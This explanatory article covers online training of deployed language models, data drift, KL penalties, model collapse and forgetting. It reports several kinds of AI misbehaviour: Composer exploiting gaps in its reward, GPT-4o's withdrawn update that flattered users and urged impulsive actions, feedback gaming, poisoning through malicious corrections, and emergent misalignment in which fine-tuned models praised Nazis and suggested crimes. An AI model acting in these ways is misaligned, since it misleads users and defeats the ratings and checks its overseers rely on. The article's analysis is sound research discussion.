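# Data drift in the online training of deployed language models: filtering the data and penalising KL divergence

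## How a deployed model is trained on its own use

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its developer sets those probabilities by training, which adjusts the billions of numbers (weights) inside the model. Usually the weights stop changing before the model is released, but some developers continue training afterward. They record what users ask, what the model answers and how users react, and use these records to update the weights of the model those same users are working with. This repeated updating is called online training. The conversations, outcomes and feedback that arrive between one update and the next make up the data stream.

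*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after release, argues for training deployed systems on the rewards they receive, because a system that ignores those rewards until its developers intervene misses possible performance gains "indefinitely". However, the data stream changes over time as users come and go, facts change, and each update alters the answers users react to. Data drift is a change over time in the probability distribution that generates the stream, and training on a drifting stream can make a model worse. Developers commonly address this by filtering the incoming data before training, or by adding a penalty that keeps the updated model's probabilities close to those of an earlier model.

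### One turn of the cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described its training cycle for two models, Tab and Composer, in unusual detail. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is a coding agent that takes a request in words, reads files, runs commands and edits the code.

The cycle begins when the company serves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to over 400 million requests a day. The editor logs each interaction. For chat models, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) represents such a log entry as the task x (with any earlier conversation), the model's response y, and the user's next turn u. For Tab, x is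 the state of the code, y is the suggestion or the decision to show none, and u is the user's acceptance or rejection.

Next the developer turns u into a label or a reward (a number that scores the response). This is easy for Tab. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion in those cases and show nothing when p is lower. The reward in actual use is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. Cursor chose to change Tab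 itself. It could instead have trained a second, smaller model to predict whether the user would accept, and hidden the suggestions with a low chance of acceptance, as GitHub's Copilot seems to have done in 2022.

In a chat the same step is much harder because u is ordinary language. A user may say thanks, complain, ask the question again or change the subject. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that one turn may imply several changes that suit different circumstances. A turn may also give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

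The developer then updates the weights, tests the result and deploys it. In each cycle for Composer, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards and computes an adjustment to all the weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become markedly worse, and deploys it if the results are good. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship a new Composer several times a day. They use live sessions because, they say, a simulated programming environment can imitate the computer well but imitates the user badly.

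### Imitation and reward

The update can take two forms. In a supervised update, the developer picks answers worth copying and trains the model to imitate them. Training raises log π(y|x) for each chosen pair, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The answers can come from a paid writer, another model or a user's correction, among other sources. In a reinforcement learning update, the model writes the answers, a person or a program assigns each a reward, and training raises the probability of answers with higher rewards and lowers the probability of those with lower rewards. Developers often use both in sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised training on ideal responses from humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals.

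Tab's updates rest on the policy gradient theorem ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions). Write R(x, y) for the reward. By the theorem, the average reward rises fastest when the weights move in the direction

E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where E stands for an average over users' prompts and the model's answers, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of answer y. A supervised update fits the same formula, with every reward set to 1 and with the answers coming from the developer's selection.

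The formula averages over answers from the current model, so it requires on-policy data, which are outputs of the same version of the model that the developer is training. These data go stale after a single update, because the logged answers then come from the previous version. Cursor therefore has to release each new version of Tab to users quickly to get fresh data. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's five-hour cycle keeps its data "fully or almost-fully on-policy". Even so, the signal is noisy and progress needs large batches, and Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

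As for results, Cursor reports that the new Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and the two models met similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely moved (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain would then lie in the unwanted suggestions that programmers no longer see. For Composer 1.5 the company ran A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare what happens:

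| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, given without sample sizes, margins of error or any outside check. Those omissions matter because gains of two or three per cent are small. The figures are also little evidence of what happens over a long run of cycles, when one would expect drift to cause harm. Composer did at times learn to exploit gaps in its reward and in Cursor's rules for selecting data.

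The Composer account describes practice in March 2026. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* reported that Cursor had already released the next version by then. In November 2026, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs.

### The reference model and KL divergence

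Anyone who wants to limit how far an update moves a model needs a fixed point and a way to measure distance from it. The fixed point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model with which the developer compares the updated one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of answers it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

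with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan, and the chatbot can only praise or criticise it. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. After some rounds of training on users' ratings, the updated model praises with probability 0.9 and criticises with probability 0.1. The KL divergence of the updated model from the reference model is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, and the gap between the two figures widens as the update goes further. If the probability of criticism falls towards zero, the first figure levels off near 0.69, while the second grows without limit.

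A real model can give far too many different answers to add up in this way. In practice, researchers compare the two models at each token of an answer that one of them has written, then combine the results. Each comparison is still a sum over every token in the vocabulary. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) limits this sum to the 256 tokens that are most likely under the model in training.

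After logging the data and before updating the model, the developer filters the examples, choosing which to keep, drop or give less weight. During the update, the developer applies a KL penalty by subtracting from the reward β times the KL divergence between the updated model and the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Two research systems

Cursor has a clear signal because programmers either keep the code or do not. Two research projects from 2026 try to run the cycle on text alone.

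Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, observe that a developer usually cannot recreate its users' environments on its own servers, and that those environments seldom provide numerical rewards. In their system, the model reads logs of its own attempts at a task and writes down general lessons. A frozen copy of the model, with these lessons in its prompt, serves as a teacher. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the model without the lessons and this teacher, until the model behaves as if the lessons were in its prompt. This moves the model towards a teacher, whereas a KL penalty limits how far training changes the model. The developer then deploys the improved model, collects new logs and repeats the process.

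They tested this on two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, one round raised the share of puzzles solved from 7.5% to 21.4%. When the teacher got the raw logs instead of the lessons, the share after training was only 7.8%, so the result depends heavily on how the system processes its logs before the update. The model kept most of its accuracy on an unrelated test of following instructions when it was trained on its own answers, but its accuracy fell clearly when it was trained on the teacher's. This difference may not come only from whose answers were used, because the second method also reversed the order of the KL divergence. The experiment tests whether the loop can work, but it provides little evidence about drift because the puzzles have fixed rules and no changing users.

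The other system, *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), involves people, or at least imitations of them. It trains personal assistants on whatever follows each of their actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judge model reads the reply and gives a reward of +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a usable correction, for example that the assistant should have checked a file first, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The assistant with the hint in its prompt then acts as teacher for the assistant without it. The system updates the assistant after every 16 samples.

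In the main test, another language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference that the opening message did not reveal. The student wanted no bold text or numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of grading, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases. The trained model met these preferences from its first response after about 10 sessions when all three users shared one model, and after 15 when each had a separate one. Two methods that store memories without changing the weights needed about 15 sessions in both setups. The trained model learned fast, but these preferences were simple, and a real user's wishes are harder to check. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns from them directly, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data.

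Cursor has since used a teacher with a hint in training a commercial product, Composer 2.5, which it released on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). If the model called a tool that did not exist, for instance, the hint was a reminder of the available tools.

### Continuous updating and occasional retraining

Many more companies train on user data than are known to update their models continuously. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all use consumers' conversations for training unless the user opts out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, and Meta gives its users in the United States no way to opt out. But permission to train on a conversation doesn't show when the training happens. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones*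 (2026) explains that Anthropic, for example, tells users who opt out that their chats will stay out of future training runs, while runs already under way keep the data they have, which suggests that the training happens in separate, dated runs.

The best public description of the slower practice is OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, published after the company withdrew an update that made the model too eager to please. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025. For each, it did new training, combined many separately tested adjustments, and evaluated the candidate through automatic tests, trials by its own experts and a small A/B test. One of the reward signals in the withdrawn update came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The process therefore has the same elements as Cursor's cycle but repeats only about every ten weeks,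 a period in which a five-hour cycle can repeat more than 300 times.

Occasional retraining gives people time to inspect the data and the candidate model, but the answers in the data come from an older model, and the weights are updated weeks after the world has changed. Continuous updating keeps the data recent but leaves only hours for inspection, and a mistake in the reward can affect the next batch the same day.

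Some systems learn from use without changing their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents, built on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, that receive feedback only after finishing a task. The weakest feedback is a single bit indicating whether the final state of a database was right or wrong. The lessons go into a memory outside the model. This is not online training, and there is no weight update for a KL penalty to limit.

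### Two kinds of shift

In the notation above, the probability of a log entry is P(x) · π(y|x) · P(u|x, y). These factors are the probabilities of the prompt, of the model's answer given the prompt, and of the user's reaction given both, and each can change separately.

Covariate shift is a change in which prompts a model receives that leaves the correct answer to any given prompt unchanged. A developer can cause it by changing a policy. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI told members of its programme for security specialists that from 29 November 2026 it would train on their sessions from personal accounts, even if they had switched training off. Including those sessions adds more questions about malicious software and unpatched software flaws to the training data, but does not change the correct analysis of a particular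 piece of code.

Concept shift is a change in the answer or the rating that goes with a given prompt. When a government raises its sales tax, users still ask a chatbot for the current rate in the same words, but last month's correct answer is now wrong. Training on the old conversations would teach the model the old rate, however highly users rated those answers at the time.

The middle factor, π(y|x), is the model itself, so it changes with every update, even if the users and the world stay the same.

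## Why the data stream changes and how the change is measured

A data stream drifts for four main reasons. The world and the users change, the product attracts different people, the model influences its own future training data, and some users deliberately supply bad data. Several of these usually happen at once.

### Users, the public and deliberate misuse

Events in the world bring new topics into the stream and make some old answers wrong, as the rise in sales tax did. Users also change as they get used to a chatbot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The earlier prompts were more casual (one was a request for sentences with the word "impartial"), while the later ones tended to be longer and to specify a format. This contrast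 probably overstates the change, because Seegmiller and Preum picked the most typical of the earlier prompts and the least familiar of the later ones.

The user population can change while each person's habits stay the same. A lower price or a launch in another country brings in people with different tasks. In the same collection of prompts, heavy users often sent one template repeatedly with small variations, while light users asked about a wider range of things. If heavy users' share of the traffic grows, templated prompts will make up more of the stream.

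Anyone who can talk to a model that learns from its users can also add to its training data. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Within a day, users acting together had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some of these messages were text that users had asked Tay to repeat, so the episode is weak evidence of how much it had learned. A coordinated group has the most influence on rare topics, where few other users write.

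### The model's influence on its own data

Suppose a chatbot starts to praise every business plan. People who want praise send it more plans, and people who want criticism go elsewhere. This shifts both the prompts and the ratings that the model is trained on in the next update.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this effect its standard mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying them. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

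θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example z. Each model is the best fit to the data that its predecessor produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

Here is one of their examples with numbers added. An event has a 70% chance of happening if the model forecasts 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, then to 74%, 74.8% and so on towards a stable forecast of 75%, which matches the outcomes it helps to cause. But a model can reach a lower squared error than this by making people more predictable. A forecast of about 83% has the lowest error, even though the event then happens only about 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more one-sided.

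Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, which means its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the weights or the data do. It must also be strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. Finally, the data must respond weakly to the model, which means the distribution moves at most ε times as far as the weights do, with ε < γ/L. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ, which is less than one.

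If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The retrained forecast then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Similarly, a forecast of light traffic can draw enough drivers to cause a jam.

The theorem gives no guarantee for language models, because their loss is not convex in the weights. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not cover data that changes for reasons other than the model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that a learner that deploys too often may shift the data enough to hamper convergence, while one that never deploys has no chance of reaching a stable point. Cursor's five-hour cycle is close to the frequent end of this range.

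Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that the model's influence be weak. He assumes that the average outcome is s + b·f, where f is the model's prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and s is a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. If training also penalises large predictions with strength δ, retraining gives

fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ) / (1 + δ).

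This settles at s/(1 + δ − b) whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ. With b = 3 and no penalty, predictions roughly triple every round, but a penalty of δ = 3 makes them converge. The result is proportional to s, so the ranking of the alternatives is right even if the scale is wrong. If s is zero, though, there is no ranking to recover. This would happen with a chatbot if the ratings reflected only tastes the model itself had formed. Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero rather than towards a reference model, so his proof does not apply directly to a KL penalty.

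### Training on the model's own text

A model's text also returns as training data, because users publish its answers, paste them into later conversations and keep its code in their files. Researchers call training on the output of earlier models recursive training. It can lead to a loss of quality or diversity, which they call model collapse.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, asked which kinds of human text make the shift worse. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small base model on 8,000 human texts and had it write new ones. They put these and fresh human texts, 4,000 in all, into a pool. They then fine-tuned a new base model on 4,000 texts from the pool and repeated the process for 20 generations. The models had 1 to 2 billion weights.

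The losses of quality and diversity depended on the share of synthetic text in each addition, and the pattern differed between datasets. On one set of tweets, a share of one sixteenth caused almost no shift. The losses grew at one eighth and one quarter, then levelled off at about one half. For Wikipedia paragraphs, the losses were greatest at intermediate shares.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues split four datasets from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia into 800 clusters of texts. They ran two chains on each cluster, with synthetic shares of one eighth and one quarter, and used regression to relate six properties of the human texts to the losses after 20 generations. Another language model judged quality. They measured diversity of meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. With all the clusters pooled, the results were:

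| Property of the human texts | Loss of diversity | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| More varied wording | Larger | Larger |
| Meanings bunched around one centre | Larger | Larger |
| Longer texts | No clear effect | Larger |
| More varied meanings | No clear effect | Smaller |
| Higher quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| More positive tone | No clear effect | Smaller |

Varied wording was the most consistent predictor, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions. When the researchers trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia texts together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects were between different sources. A developer might therefore see a model's style deteriorate in one kind of task but not in others. The shift also affected content. In chains trained on tweets by US senators, neutral tweets gradually replaced those at both political extremes.

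These are correlations across clusters, and the set-up differs from online training. Each generation started from a fresh base model, whereas a developer who trains online keeps updating the same weights, so damage from one round can carry over to the next. The chains also had no users who could reject a bad text.

Whether collapse occurs depends heavily on whether the human data is kept or replaced. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output. Dataset size did not explain the difference, since replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets still made the models worse, though more slowly.

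*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues because Dohmatob and colleagues use a stricter standard, asking whether more data will keep reducing the error rather than only whether the error stays bounded over the generations. In their simplest model, with abundant data, the extra error is proportional to the mismatch between synthetic and real data multiplied by the square of the synthetic share. A 1% share scales the mismatch down to a ten-thousandth, but no amount of additional data removes the remaining error. *Strong Model Collapse* also holds the quality of the synthetic data fixed, whereas in a loop it can improve along with the model.

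Later theoretical results are more encouraging for training loops that keep receiving human data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies repeated estimates of a normal distribution from a growing pool of samples that aren't labelled as real or synthetic. If each batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge to the true distribution, but convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic.

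Hardt's calculations suggest how slowly a language model can approach the human distribution when 90% of the new data in each round is synthetic. If the developer trains only on the latest batch, the model's distance from that distribution shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping old data protects a model from collapse but also preserves old errors. The calculations assume unlimited data in each round, so they leave out the sampling errors that cause collapse.

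All of these studies assume a supply of human data that the model has not influenced. A chat log contains less of this data than it seems to, because the model writes the answers and the user's next message responds to them. The best candidates for such data are outcomes that the model cannot easily influence, such as whether a program passes its tests, and answers from experts who have not seen the model's answers.

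### How far users' prompts have moved

Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift in prompts using WildChat, a collection of about a million requests from people who had free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They took 479,000 English opening prompts with their answers, dated April 2023 to May 2024, and divided them by time, type of user and place. For the division by time, they used twelve equal-sized batches, which they call months.

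They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on prompts and answers from one part of the collection. They then compared each one, on prompts from another part, with a model trained on data from that other part. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They measured the shift with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

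| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to rival | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%. This is the share of comparisons lost, averaged over the three rows, not a 73% drop in accuracy. When the training and test data differed only in time, the disadvantage was modest, although it tended to grow with the gap between them.

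The test over time was also mild. The rival model had trained on all months up to and including the one under test, so for the last month only about a twelfth of its training prompts were new in this sense. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Prompts differed less between types of user than over time, as measured by MAUVE, yet the loss rate was twice as high. Such lopsided results are surprising for two versions of the same base model. WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, so the groups may have differed in answer quality as well as in prompts. The size of the MAUVE shift is therefore a poor guide for comparing the harm from different kinds of shift.

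### Detecting drift

To detect drift, a developer compares a reference window, such as the prompts from the month before the last update, with a current window. The simplest comparison uses topic shares. Suppose a program sorts prompts into programming, writing and tax, and their shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 35%, 30% and 35% as the deadline for tax returns approaches. The KL divergence of the new shares from the old is

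KL(new‖old) = 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.50) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.30) + 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.071.

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Many companies use the population stability index instead, which adds up (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share) over the topics:

PSI = (−0.15) · ln(0.35/0.50) + 0 + 0.15 · ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.137.

The index is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, so the order of the windows does not matter. A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift, but small samples can produce such values by chance. With three topics, even if the topic mix has not changed, the index averages about 0.08 for windows of 50 prompts and about 0.004 for windows of 1,000.

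Topic shares miss changes within a topic, for example from short questions about code to requests for whole programs. Embeddings can detect these changes. MAUVE groups the embeddings of both windows into clusters and uses KL divergences to compare how often texts from each window fall into each cluster. The result depends on the embeddings and the sample size, so it needs a baseline like the 0.96 that Seegmiller and Preum obtained from random samples.

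A third method is to train a classifier to predict which window a prompt came from, then test it on prompts it has not seen. If the windows are the same size and the classifier is right only half the time, it has detected no difference. If it does much better, the prompts it classifies most confidently show what has changed. Sometimes the change is trivial, such as a new date in every prompt.

None of these methods identifies why the data changed. In Hardt's framework, two successive retrainings are enough to work out how strongly the model influences its data, but only if nothing else changes the data in the meantime. A more practical approach is to keep serving an older version to a random group of users. Both groups experience the same outside events, so a lasting difference between their prompts suggests that the model caused it.

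More importantly, all three methods measure only the distribution of prompts, P(x). In the example, the index of 0.137 reflects a rush of tax questions, but the right answer to each question may be the same as before. A rise in sales tax would change some of the right answers, which is concept shift, but could leave the topic shares, the embeddings and the classifier's accuracy unchanged, and the index at zero.

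The developer can detect this only with fresh labels, and has to sample recent prompts, get correct answers from experts or an up-to-date source, and compare them with the answers in the training data. Repeating the same questions at regular intervals is especially useful, because a change in the labels then cannot come from a change in the prompts. Users' ratings are cheaper but less reliable, because a user who does not know about the new tax rate may still give the old answer a thumbs-up.

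## How training on drifted data makes a model worse

A change in the data stream can damage a model only once the developer trains on the new data, and it can do so in four ways. An update can overwrite older abilities or train the model towards wrong answers. Bad examples on one subject can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. An update can also go wrong because an older version of the model wrote the answers in the log.

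### Forgetting

All of a language model's abilities share the same weights. Write g_new for the gradient of the error on the new data, g_old for the gradient of the error on an older task, and η for the size of the training step. A step that reduces the error on the new data changes the error on the older task by about

−η · (g_old · g_new),

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing ones. In the negative case, every step towards the new task makes the model worse at the older one. Examples of the older task would pull the weights back, but a stream that has drifted contains few of them. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

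How much a model forgets depends on the kind of update. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting after supervised training and after reinforcement learning, at equal performance on a new task. Three experiments trained copies of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. In supervised training on maths and chemistry, the model imitated correct solutions from larger models. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. Forgetting was measured on six benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. A fourth experiment trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

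Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their scores on the older benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with supervised learning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost older abilities. The loss was sharpest when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with a steep drop on the older benchmarks. Supervised training on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion weights, so using a moderately larger model did not prevent it.

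Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find out what predicts forgetting. This would have taken too much compute with language models, so they used a small network that had already learned to classify pictures of clothes, and measured how much of that ability it lost as it learned a new task. In the new task, the network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the updated model π, averaged over inputs from the new task. A quadratic fit to this divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for KL(π‖π₀) and 0.58 for the best measure of change in the weights.

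The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes the 0.96 figure without mentioning that it comes from the digit task, but 0.71 is the better guide for anyone who trains a language model. The measure is still useful at that level, because a developer can compute it on the new prompts alone, without a list of everything the model could do before.

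The digit task also helps explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Suppose the original network, shown an even digit, gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.15 and each odd label 0.05. Supervised training with the label 0 for every even digit pushes the probability of 0 up to 1. The KL divergence of the updated network from the original is then ln(1/0.15), or about 1.90. Reinforcement learning rewards any even label, so ideally it reduces the probability of each odd label to 0 and raises that of each even label to 0.2. The divergence is then only ln(0.2/0.15), or about 0.29, although both networks are now always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training with the policy gradient ends at the perfect solution closest to the original network, though under assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet.

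Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, they chose the labels for supervised training to keep the network as close as possible to the original, and the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. In the other, they used the chemistry questions to compare methods with and without on-policy data, and with and without a push away from wrong answers. Only the on-policy data made a clear difference, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' results on their puzzle games.

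Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. They did not test the largest models, a wider range of generative tasks, or reinforcement learning on data from older versions of the model. The last of these matters most for online training, where logged answers are usually at least slightly out of date. They also trained each model on only one new task, while an online model may go through hundreds of updates in a row.

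### Wrong targets

Training that rewards the wrong answers can make a model worse even if the model keeps all its older abilities. Concept shift causes this when the developer trains on old conversations, as with the outdated sales tax. Recent data can do the same if users' ratings don't match what is good for them.

According to Lambert, the reward usually keeps climbing during such training, while the real quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns high rewards on new examples too, so testing it on fresh ratings will not reveal the problem.

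The clearest public example is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and later withdrew. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trained it as one of its occasional batch updates, so the example shows that using ratings as a reward can make a model worse, but not how a continuous training loop behaves.

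The changes included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

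An example with invented numbers shows how the weight given to user ratings can change which response training favours. Suppose an honest critique of a business plan scores 0.8 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while empty praise scores 0.4 and has a 90% chance. If the ratings have weight w in the total reward and quality has weight 1 − w, the critique's expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2w and the praise's is 0.4 + 0.5w. The critique has the higher reward while w is below about 0.57. Above that, training favours praise, even though users rate both responses as they did before. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore change the model's behaviour considerably.

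OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it measured something the training had already rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It monitored the model for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

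If GPT-4o had been on a five-hour training cycle, it would have been updated about nine more times in those two days, each time on users' reactions to an already sycophantic model. Online training also gives a model time to learn feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings in ways other than serving the user well. Researchers have produced this behaviour with simulated users.

### Bad examples that change unrelated behaviour

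Training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model behave badly on subjects the answers don't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, models with this broad misalignment scored 47.4%, lower than the original model.

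*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant would give such an answer in that situation.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. They generated sets of 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct or incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when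 asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to notice.

They found the same spread when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. This setup is closer to training on user feedback, since the model received only a numerical reward and no bad answers to copy. The result suggests that the model already had a tendency to misbehave and that training only had to strengthen it.

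The model's internal activity provides further evidence for this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers in a narrow area strengthens a malicious character. This makes those answers more likely, but the same character also behaves badly elsewhere.

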